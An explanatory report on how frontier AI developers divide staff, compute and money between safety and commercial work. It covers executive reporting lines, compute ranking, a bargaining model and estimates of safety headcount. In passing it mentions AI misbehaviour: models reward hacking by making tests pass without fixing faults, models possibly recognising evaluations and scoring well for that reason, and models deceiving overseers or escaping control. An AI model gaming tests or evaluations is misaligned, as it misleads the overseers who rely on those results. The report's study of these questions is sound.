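# How frontier AI developers divide staff, compute and money between safety and commercial work

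## What is divided, and who decides

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do little else. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI do the same work inside larger companies. All of them follow roughly the same cycle. Researchers train a model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, test it, and load it onto servers. Customers pay to use it, either through a monthly subscription or by the token, which is a small unit of the text, code or images that the model reads and writes. That revenue, along with investors' money, pays for the next model. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times its revenue a year earlier, according to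 Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

Frontier AI developers do three kinds of work. Capability research aims to make models stronger. Commercial teams build, sell and support products for paying customers. Safety work aims to reduce the harm that models may do. All three need compute, meaning computing power, which companies count in chips, chip-hours or money. A company could take a rack of chips it uses to answer customers' questions and instead use it to train the next model, or to test whether that model would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 share prospectus that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company did not disclose how it decides the split. Staff are nearly as easy to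 reassign, since someone who can study deception in a large model can usually also help make the model better at writing code.

### The resources

OpenAI's headcount was roughly 4,500 in March 2026, according to the technology news site The Information. A team with plenty of researchers can still get little done without chips to run experiments on, as some at OpenAI have complained. Researchers there apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), and people close to the company said that those working on something other than large language models were often refused or received too little to validate their research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the suggestion that the company was turning away from research, and said that long-term, foundational research still took most of its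 compute and investment. Both accounts may be right, because particular teams can go short even when research as a whole gets the majority. The complaints came from video, image and other non-language projects, so they are not evidence that safety teams went short too.

Compute is scarce even for the richest buyers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference in June 2026 that the world would not have enough of it to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of the first-half spending went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That breakdown does not list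 safety research separately. Safety research is presumably counted in the larger share, with capability research, while some of the checks that run as Claude answers customers may be counted in the smaller share.

Developers can't always turn money into compute quickly. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but it told investors that customer demand exceeded the compute it had. It had bought much of that compute 12 to 18 months ahead. A safety team that gets more money this quarter may therefore be able to hire people but not get them chips. xAI has instead exchanged compute for money. It agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use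 most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Pay and equity determine whether a team can fill its posts. Equity is part-ownership of the company, usually in shares or options, and its value rises with the company's commercial success for safety and sales staff alike. Companies also recruit with compute. Epoch AI recounts that when Meta was building up its frontier lab in late 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". A safety team that matches a rival's salary but not its compute may still lose the candidate.

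Calendar time before a launch is harder to add. Testers need a nearly finished model, so if training runs late and the launch date stays fixed, they have fewer days to test. In a July 2026 memo, Chen told OpenAI's staff that release cycles "have come down greatly" and that the company had bigger coordination challenges around safety than ever before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Extra staff help only up to a point, because some tests have to follow others and outside experts need time to read the results. Developers can also delay the launch. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

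Authority, the power to make the company wait, takes no resources until someone uses it. A launch gate is a safety decision required before a model can be trained further, used internally or released. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. Teams much lower in the company also hold some of this authority. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious monitoring alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November 2026 the company had added a central switch called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case (an evidence-based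 argument that the work is safe enough), and that an order to stop the job cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

A few people with the power to delay a launch may do more for safety than a large research group without it. A well-staffed testing team that lacks this power could find a serious problem a week before launch, and the developer could still release the model without waiting for the team's report.

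### What counts as safety work

Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests and cutting off customers who keep making them. Monitoring means watching what models do, both in research and in customers' use, and it requires additional compute. In August 2026 OpenAI put this overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than training it. Security protects models and research systems from theft and intrusion, and lately it also limits what the models themselves can access.

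Companies group these activities differently, so a figure for "safety" is hard to interpret without knowing which activities it covers. In its August post, OpenAI names monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards and says little about the cost of testing. Another developer might leave security out of its safety figure because every technology company needs it.

Even with an agreed list, some work serves both safety and commercial ends. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which tests and protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes "instruction alignment" among its safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning that the model consistently understands and follows instructions, even vague ones, and that those instructions rule out severe harm. Customers pay for much the same quality. Work on reward hacking, where a model finds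 ways to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted, also serves both ends. A coding model that makes the tests pass without fixing the fault is a bad product as well as a concern for alignment researchers.

Security also serves both safety and commercial purposes. The security programme in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training data and customer data together. The same encryption guards against two risks: stolen weights could give criminals a dangerous model, and they could give a competitor, for free, a model that was very expensive to train.

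One way to sort safety work is to ask whether the company would do it on the same scale if it cared only about revenue. Most work on instruction-following would pass this test, as would much security work. Most research into whether some future model might deceive its overseers would not, at least not yet. The test is hypothetical, and two honest managers could disagree about the same team. A safeguard can also protect people just as well when the motive for it is commercial. But the test helps estimate how much safety work would be at risk if money became tight.

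### Who decides

The table below shows who holds the main posts at the two companies that have disclosed the most. The Anthropic column is based on Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), updated where later changes are known.

| Function | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sam Altman | Dario Amodei |
| President | Greg Brockman | Daniela Amodei, who oversees core operations |
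| Research | Mark Chen, chief research officer | Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| Safety | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety | Jan Leike, head of alignment science |
| Security | Under Brockman since March 2026 | Vitaly Gudanets, chief information security officer |
| Products | Brockman | Mike Krieger, who has since become head of Labs |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, holds the formal power. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, he or a person he designates makes all final decisions on deployment, accepts any remaining risk, and provides the resources to carry out the framework. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. Management appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. It can also make decisions without the group, which cannot block or delay them. The board's Safety and Security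 Committee can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Under this arrangement, the same person controls the budget and decides whether to launch. If a staff shortage leaves an important test half done, that person must decide whether to launch anyway. They could have paid for more staff and can still fix the problem, but they have an obvious reason to think it is small.

Several other officers, including the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out how OpenAI meets its legal duties. Being able to propose changes to these rules does not give them a say over compute or salaries.

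On 24 March 2026 Altman told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, The Information reported. Chen took over safety and Brockman took over security. The launch rules stayed the same, but Chen also runs capability research, so when a safety team and a capability team want the same chips, he now hears the dispute first and settles it unless someone takes it higher. Safety staff lost their direct line to the chief executive, but their new superior knows the research programme in detail and has a large say in its compute, which may be more useful to them day to day.

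Chen went further in July, when he put the safety teams under Glaese, who already led alignment, as part of a wider merger of safety with research. He said he wanted safety work to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Around the same time, Brockman took permanent charge of the ChatGPT product business, PYMNTS reported. By August he was getting more involved at every level of the company ahead of an expected share listing, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). If security still reports to him, he is responsible both for locking down OpenAI's systems and for products that require opening those systems to customers. Reporting lines were also partly at issue in a separate dispute over whether OpenAI had broken up its catastrophic-risk team. The company denied breaking up the team and said its research leads all report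 to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Less is public about how Anthropic settles such questions. Kaplan guides the long-term research agenda and oversees the development of new models, so there too a single executive has a stake in both caution and capability. The engineering organisation reports to Daniela Amodei through the chief technology officer, Rahul Patil. Finance has more influence than it would in most research organisations, because the company must commit to chips long before it knows how many it will need. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, spends 30 to 40 per cent of his time on compute. The founders, who hold a special class of share, and a trust that helps choose the board sit above all of these executives.

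When an AI developer is a unit of a larger company, the parent divides compute among its businesses before the developer divides its own share. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and also serves Gemini, Google's own model, to companies. Google DeepMind shares the other half with other internal uses, such as the recommender systems that choose which videos or advertisements a person sees. Epoch tentatively guesses that DeepMind's work, including running its models for customers, takes slightly under half of Google's total.

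DeepMind's parent company divides resources among its businesses before DeepMind's managers divide the lab's share, so a safety researcher there can lose chips to a video recommender unrelated to frontier models. In return, the parent's other businesses can fund the lab, which need not raise its own capital. Meta's lab is in a similar position. Outside estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems. This makes it hard for outsiders to measure safety's share, because the result depends on which total they use. The same safety team would look several times smaller as a share of Google's compute than as a share of DeepMind's research compute.

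Anyone who wants to judge how a particular developer makes the division can start with these questions:

- Who approves a safety team's request for staff or chips, and who hears the appeal?
- How many people work on safety, and which kinds of safety work does the count include?
- What share of compute do they get, and of which total?
- Do safety staff earn what capability researchers of the same standing earn, and do they stay?
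- Do they sit together under one head or inside the research and product teams, and who sets their priorities?
- What would it take for management to move their people or chips to something else?
- After a serious incident, how fast can the company shift resources to safety, and for how long does it leave them there?
- Who can stop a launch, and has anyone done it?

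## How budgets are bargained for

OpenAI's executives rank researchers' requests for compute against one another. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen said that he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 research projects every one to two months, try to understand each one, and rank them. He said their compute allocations also show the research staff of about 500 what the priorities are.

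Two people can't study 300 projects closely that often. Half an hour on each would take 150 hours, or almost four working weeks. They must rely heavily on what they already know and on what project leaders tell them. This favours work whose results are quick to explain, and it also rewards lobbying. Chen said that people were "very creative" in trying to make "backroom deals" for chips.

Chen and Pachocki give priority to projects that advance a core research plan, and everything else has to be "clearly number two". Chen said that exploratory research gets more compute than training the models themselves, which suggests the plan is more than a list of products. He gave the example of reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI bet on it more than two years earlier, when the idea was unpopular. A safety team could make a similar case for a long-term alignment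 project, but it would have more trouble making one for dangerous-capability testing, which may not advance the research plan at all.

Chen said the hardest decisions were telling people that OpenAI couldn't fund their project for now. Since the exercise repeats, a rejected project can presumably try again a month or two later, but an approved one also has to defend its place. A safety project that needs a year to produce results would go through six to twelve rankings before it had much to show. The chief executive can also change priorities between rounds. In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. In the interview, which came out that month, Chen warned against chasing rivals with small updates that put a company ahead for only a few weeks.

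Two months later a person familiar with OpenAI's research told the Financial Times, in a report that The Irish Times carried, that life outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political". Jerry Tworek, a vice-president who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study how a model could keep learning without forgetting what it already knew. People close to him said the leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years at the company.

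Chen rejected the "political" description and pointed to "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on long-term questions. People familiar with the dispute also said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model was more promising. An honest scientific refusal can look political to the researcher who receives it, especially when the person he has to persuade is one of the two who rank the projects. Tworek's project wasn't safety work, but his case shows that even a senior researcher with a serious idea could fail to win resources for work outside the main plan. A safety team with a less prominent leader couldn't expect easier treatment.

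### What commercial teams bring

Commercial teams bring in the money that pays for much of the compute. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint (2026). About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), which covers the share prospectus Anthropic published in October. If a chip shortage limits how much those customers can use Claude, Anthropic loses revenue at once. A product manager asking for more capacity can therefore estimate how much revenue Anthropic would lose by refusing, which few safety researchers can do for their own requests.

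Large customers add to the pressure. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, and that many customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time. If one of the five complained that a safeguard was blocking legitimate work, executives would have a strong reason to listen. The five largest customers' influence is weakening, though, as their share of revenue fell from 36% in the first quarter to about 21% in the third.

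Anthropic has much less freedom to cut spending. By 30 September it had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). About half of its commitments fall due through 2030, Mint reported. The minimum payments include $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and Anthropic owes most of that whether or not it uses the chips. The agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, are easier to leave, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. Even so, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments.

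Under these contracts, Anthropic saves nothing by leaving a chip idle, so when it gives a chip to a safety team, it gives up only what that chip would have earned or achieved elsewhere. While customers want more compute than the company has, that loss is large and the commercial teams have the stronger claim. If demand fell short, Anthropic would have chips it had already paid for and couldn't sell, and safety teams could use them with little loss to other work. But the company would also be short of money and might cut safety staff.

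Commercial teams also need new models often. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a confidential September draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". In the public version, the company again tied revenue to releasing more capable models. It also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a six-week delay could use up about a third of the closed models' lead.

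The 80% figure overstates the cost of delay. Many customers who move to the newest Claude would have kept paying for the old one if the new one had been late. A delay loses only the extra usage that the better model would have attracted and the customers who switch to a rival in the meantime. Companies also have a legal reason to list risks generously in a prospectus, since investors may sue over any they leave out. But anyone inside Anthropic who wants to argue against a delay can still use these statements.

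Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for the company's models to help build their successors, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Capability researchers can use that reading to argue that the company's survival depends on giving them chips. A safety team asking for some of those chips has to answer this argument as well as the one about this quarter's sales.

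### What safety teams bring

A safety team has the most direct leverage when a model must pass its review before launch, because commercial teams care about release dates. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, The Indian Express reported. A team that can cause such a delay can offer the commercial side a quicker and more predictable review in return for the staff and chips to carry it out. The leverage is weaker where a chief executive can overrule the reviewers, as at OpenAI.

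Safety teams also have expertise that is hard to replace. A developer can't quickly train someone to design a test for deception in a model that may recognise when it is being tested. Rivals want the same people, which makes a threat to leave more credible. Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. But people who leave lose their say over the models they were worried about.

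Resignations can also have public effects. In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that a researcher had quit Anthropic days earlier and said that the people building AI believe it could kill all humans by the end of the decade. The timing suggests that the two events are connected but doesn't prove it.

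A safety team can argue that it protects the company's reputation. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier model could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is a reason to spend on safety, but a weaker one if an accident hurts every developer, because the careless developer then bears only part of the harm and a careful one can still suffer from a rival's mistake. A manager who cares only about profit would then spend less on safety than would be best for the industry.

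Legal requirements are harder to bargain away. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products, among other subjects. Anthropic warned investors that the scrutiny could force it to change how it develops, tests or releases models. A safety manager who can say that a test is legally necessary no longer has to prove that it's worth more than another team's project. This helps only with work that the law covers, so it does little for research into how some future model might escape control.

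### Why safety ranks badly

Safety work often succeeds by preventing an accident. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. That would be an excellent result if the incident could kill thousands of people. But a year without an incident is 99% likely with the safeguard and 98% likely without it, so executives can learn almost nothing from such a year about whether the safeguard worked. The safety team would need many decades of records to show the difference, and it has to defend its budget again in a month or two.

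The costs of safety work are much easier to measure than its benefits. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of $33 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Finance staff could calculate how much income the company would lose if a team caught those customers sooner, but the harm prevented would be much harder to calculate. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic said in the September draft that returns on its safety investments were uncertain and described the work as "resource-intensive".

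*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models a worker who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure some results better than others. In a simple case with two tasks, the employer pays a bonus of a₁ for each unit of measured output on the first and a₂ on the second, and the worker finds an extra hour equally burdensome on either. The worker will put effort into both only if a₁ equals a₂, and will otherwise spend all the time on the task that pays more. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, a₂ is zero, so any bonus on the first task draws the worker away from the second.

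Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs both easily measured and hard-to-measure work may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus for either. This works if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as many will. Holmström and Milgrom also showed why an employer might split the two kinds of work between jobs, so that people with easily measured work can have strong incentives without neglecting the rest. Schools face this problem when they pay teachers for test scores and get less teaching of whatever the tests leave out.

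At a frontier developer, a research manager may have to divide a team's time between raising a model's coding score and looking for signs that it deceives users. If next month's compute depends mainly on the coding score, the manager has a good reason to postpone the deception work, even if everyone agrees it matters. The comparison with Holmström and Milgrom's analysis isn't exact, because they studied pay and Chen's ranking distributes chips. But researchers need chips to succeed, and they respond to the prospect of getting more much as they would to a bonus.

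Safety teams can measure some of their work, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks. These measurements can help them in a ranking, but they can also reproduce the same problem inside the safety budget, with measurable work on refusals crowding out research on deception. The measurements may also be unreliable. Anthropic told investors that models' possible awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model could score well because it is safe or because it recognised the test.

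### A model of the bargain

A simple model from economics shows how leverage could affect the shares that safety and commercial work receive. Its numbers are invented and don't estimate what any developer does. Suppose a safety team and a commercial side, which here includes capability research, have to divide 100 units of compute. If they fail to agree, safety gets d_S units, the commercial side gets d_C, and the rest is wasted in disputes, stalled projects and late launches. Both sides can therefore gain from a deal.

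John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that two such parties would choose the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible, where each side's gain is what it gets beyond its fallback. Later economists allowed for unequal bargaining power. If safety gets x units and its bargaining power is b, a number between 0 and 1, the parties choose x to maximise

(x − d_S)^b × (100 − x − d_C)^(1 − b).

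The solution is

x = d_S + b(100 − d_S − d_C).

Each side's fallback is the amount it could count on without a deal. Safety gets its fallback plus a fraction b of whatever remains after both sides have received theirs. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, safety's fallback is 2, the commercial side's is 60, and b is 0.2. That leaves 38 units to bargain over, so safety gets 2 plus a fifth of 38, or 9.6 units. If safety then gains control of a launch gate, the commercial side could still train models without a deal but might not be able to release them on time. If its fallback drops to 40 as a result, safety's share rises to 13.6 units, even though nobody has become more convinced that safety matters.

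| Case | d_S | d_C | b | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 60 | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| Safety controls a launch gate | 2 | 40 | 0.2 | 13.6 |
| Safety has a guaranteed minimum of 7 units | 7 | 60 | 0.2 | 13.6 |
| Safety has more bargaining power | 2 | 60 | 0.3 | 13.4 |
| Safety staff threaten to resign | 0 | 50 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

With these numbers, raising safety's guaranteed minimum by five units does as much for safety as cutting the commercial side's fallback by 20, because safety keeps 80% of any increase in its own fallback but gains only 20% of any reduction in the other side's. The threat to resign achieves little because carrying it out would hurt both sides. The commercial side would lose the safety staff's expertise, and safety work at the company would get nothing.

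Bargaining power often depends on which side can wait longer. Commercial teams are least willing to wait just before a launch, when customers are expecting the model and the marketing is ready, so a safety team can probably get the most from them then. But chips that arrive a week before launch are of little use for testing that model, so a sensible safety team would bargain for chips to test the next one.

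The model's biggest omission is the chief executive. In real companies, someone above the safety and commercial teams decides the division. A chief executive who shares the safety team's aims might give it 15 units without any threat from the team. One who doesn't could override the launch gate, which would return the commercial fallback to 60. Outsiders can't tell whether a generous safety budget reflects a strong team or a sympathetic chief executive until the chief executive changes or money gets tight. At Anthropic, the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so their aims matter a great deal. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to give up for safety. If he's right, investors reading it would underestimate the safety team's bargaining position.

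The model also assumes that the total amount of compute is fixed and that every unit is worth the same. In practice, a safety team's first few units may be worth far more than its fiftieth. Some alignment research also improves products, so giving it chips doesn't necessarily hurt the commercial side. And because the two sides bargain again every month or two, a safety team that blocked a launch over a trivial problem might win that round but lose executives' trust, making them less likely to take its next warning seriously.

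### Trading compute for delay

Some people who work on AI safety argue that safety teams should delay launches less in exchange for more compute and more money for salaries. They say capability researchers hate it when a safety review delays their release, but mind much less if safety takes 5% of the compute, and less still if a separate team does good work out of their way. For a safety team, 5% of a frontier developer's compute is a huge amount, so the two sides could both gain from the trade.

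If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, a run that would take 100 days with all of them takes about 105 days with 95% of them. Losing 23% of the chips would delay the same run by about a month. So a capability team that cares mainly about dates should be willing to give up 5% of its chips to avoid a month's delay. At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, 5% would be worth almost $500 million a quarter, enough to pay for many safety experiments.

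There is some evidence that leaders see delay as damaging. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. But the complaints at OpenAI show that researchers mind very much when they can't get enough chips to finish an experiment. A 5% cut spread evenly across the company might cause little trouble, but taking the same amount from two or three teams could end their projects, and they would fight it as hard as any delay.

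A developer can also lose less from a delay than the arithmetic implies, because it can use the chips from a postponed training run to serve customers or run other experiments in the meantime. Sometimes compute can't replace delay. When a test has found a dangerous fault in a finished model, more chips for next year's research won't make that model safe to release this week. Extra alignment compute also wouldn't have protected Anthropic's next model from thieves.

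Sceptics reply that a safety team that never delays anything may exist only for appearances. The company spends a relatively small amount and gets good publicity, while its main research continues unchanged. They point out that OpenAI dissolved a safety team after promising it 20% of its compute, a share large enough that it could have slowed releases. Supporters of the trade answer that a bargain can benefit both sides without slowing a release, because the safety team can hire very good researchers and do a lot of work that would not otherwise exist. Supporters accept that this depends on the work being useful.

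In the bargaining model, the trade that both sides of this debate could accept may not last. The launch gate raised safety's share from 9.6 to 13.6. If the safety team gives up the gate for good in exchange for 4 more units of compute, the commercial side's fallback returns to 60, and at the next ranking that side has no reason to keep providing the extra compute. The safety team would do better to keep the gate and use it rarely, or to get a guarantee that the compute will stay. It can still make concessions on what annoys capability researchers most, for instance by testing earlier and giving them more warning of problems.

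A lack of launch delays doesn't show whether a safety team has influence, because a team that finds faults early and gets them fixed won't need to delay much. Better evidence is whether the team's findings have changed a model, its safeguards or its release terms. Public delays are weak evidence too. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could check the new one, and that the products Anthropic was selling had arrived on schedule. It accepted that something probably did move, because Anthropic had disclosed a similar delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

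Developers can also plan for longer tests. Anthropic lengthened the testing period for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, and used more kinds of evaluation. "Pacing is not like pausing," Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at the company, told reporters, according to Hindustan Times. Commercial teams can plan customer and marketing schedules around a test period they know about months ahead, so it should cause less resentment than an unexpected stop. The safety team gets its testing time without having to argue for it in the last week, as long as the developer doesn't shorten the tests when training runs late.

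## Counting the people who work on safety

Frontier AI developers have been unwilling to say how many people they employ to work on safety. When the companies declined to give figures to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) reported the firm's March estimate that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three companies had 254 in total, which Olson did not break down by company.

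According to a column in Mint, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates of their safety staff were too low, but none offered a better number. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and DeepMind said it had an "extensive team" across the company. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety was part of all its key teams. xAI didn't reply.

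Anyone repeating or improving this estimate has to decide which jobs count as safety work, find the people who do them, choose a total to divide by, and allow for error. Each step can change the result a good deal.

### Which jobs to count

Glass.ai used a broad definition, counting people who align models with human values, keep them secure, or stop them from harming users' mental health. A September 2025 count of the whole AI safety field was much narrower. It included 40 people in technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, 85 in all. Glass.ai's total, which also includes xAI, is more than four times as large. Six months of hiring can't plausibly explain that, so most of the gap must come from different definitions and methods.

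The field-wide count found about 600 full-time equivalents doing technical safety work and 500 doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The count covered only organisations that its compiler recognised as contributing significantly to safety, and he estimated their staff largely from their websites. An academic objected that this left out many university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety, and the compiler agreed. Other errors made the count too high. A researcher at a centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, and the list includes one organisation twice. The total of 1,100 is useful as a rough size for the specialist field, but adding Glass.ai's 373 to it would count many people twice.

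Job titles also don't reliably show who works on safety. According to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*, OpenAI advertised for someone to lead the "strategic narrative" of a team that investigates misuse, with duties that included explaining the company's safety efforts to the public. A search for the word "safety" would find that job, although it isn't safety work under the definition used here. The same search would miss an engineer who builds the system that monitors models but has the title "software engineer", even though that work fits the definition.

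People who work on safety part-time are harder to count. Suppose ten engineers each spend one day a week on safeguards. A count of full-time safety staff would include none of them, a count of everyone who contributes would include all ten, and a count of full-time equivalents would add two. Anthropic's objection to the figure of 119 may be partly about people like these, although it referred to people whose "day job" is reducing risk. The full-time-equivalent figure is the best guide to how much work gets done, but outsiders can rarely calculate it because public profiles don't show how people divide their time.

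### Finding them

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might work on safety. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people taking part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. Many of these people aren't employees, so including them inflates the safety count without adding to the 11,000.

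The search probably also missed relevant staff at every company, as Olson acknowledged. Some staff have no public profile, or one that is years out of date, and security specialists have good reason not to publicize what they protect. Others have a generic title and nothing online that connects them to safety.

A simple correction shows how much these errors could matter. Let p be the fraction of the people found who really do work full time on safety, and r the fraction of all full-time safety staff whom the search found. Then

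true number = 373 × p ÷ r.

If 80% of the people found belong on the list and the search found 90% of those it should have, the true number is about 330. If 95% belong and the search found only half of those it should have, the true number is about 710. These rates are guesses, but an analyst could test the share found by checking how many of the people named on a company's recent safety papers appear on the list. If 60 out of 100 do, the search found about 60% of the people it should have, and probably a smaller share of staff who don't publish, since they are harder to find.

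In July 2026 Anthropic said it already had hundreds of employees who worked only on safety, according to *Κολοσσός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προσλαμβάνει 32 ειδικούς*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis about reporting by Axios. "Hundreds" should mean at least 200. If Glass.ai's count of 119 had grown as fast as the rest of the company, it would have reached only about 165 by then. Either Glass.ai missed a fair number of people, or Anthropic's definition is broader, or safety teams grew faster than the company did. The companies' complaint that the count was too low therefore looks at least partly right for Anthropic.

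### Choosing the total

Anthropic is growing so fast that a count of its employees goes out of date within months. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which took the figures from the company's prospectus. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, published after the prospectus, still repeated an estimate of "more than 2,500". A count of 119 safety staff is 4.8% of 2,500 employees but 2.2% of 5,300.

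Neither figure is right, because Glass.ai counted Anthropic's 119 safety staff in March, between the two dates in the company's prospectus. Anthropic had about 3,100 employees in mid-March if it grew by a steady percentage each month between those dates, or about 3,950 if it added the same number of people each month. On these estimates, safety staff made up between 3.0% and 3.8% of its employees, close to the average for the four companies.

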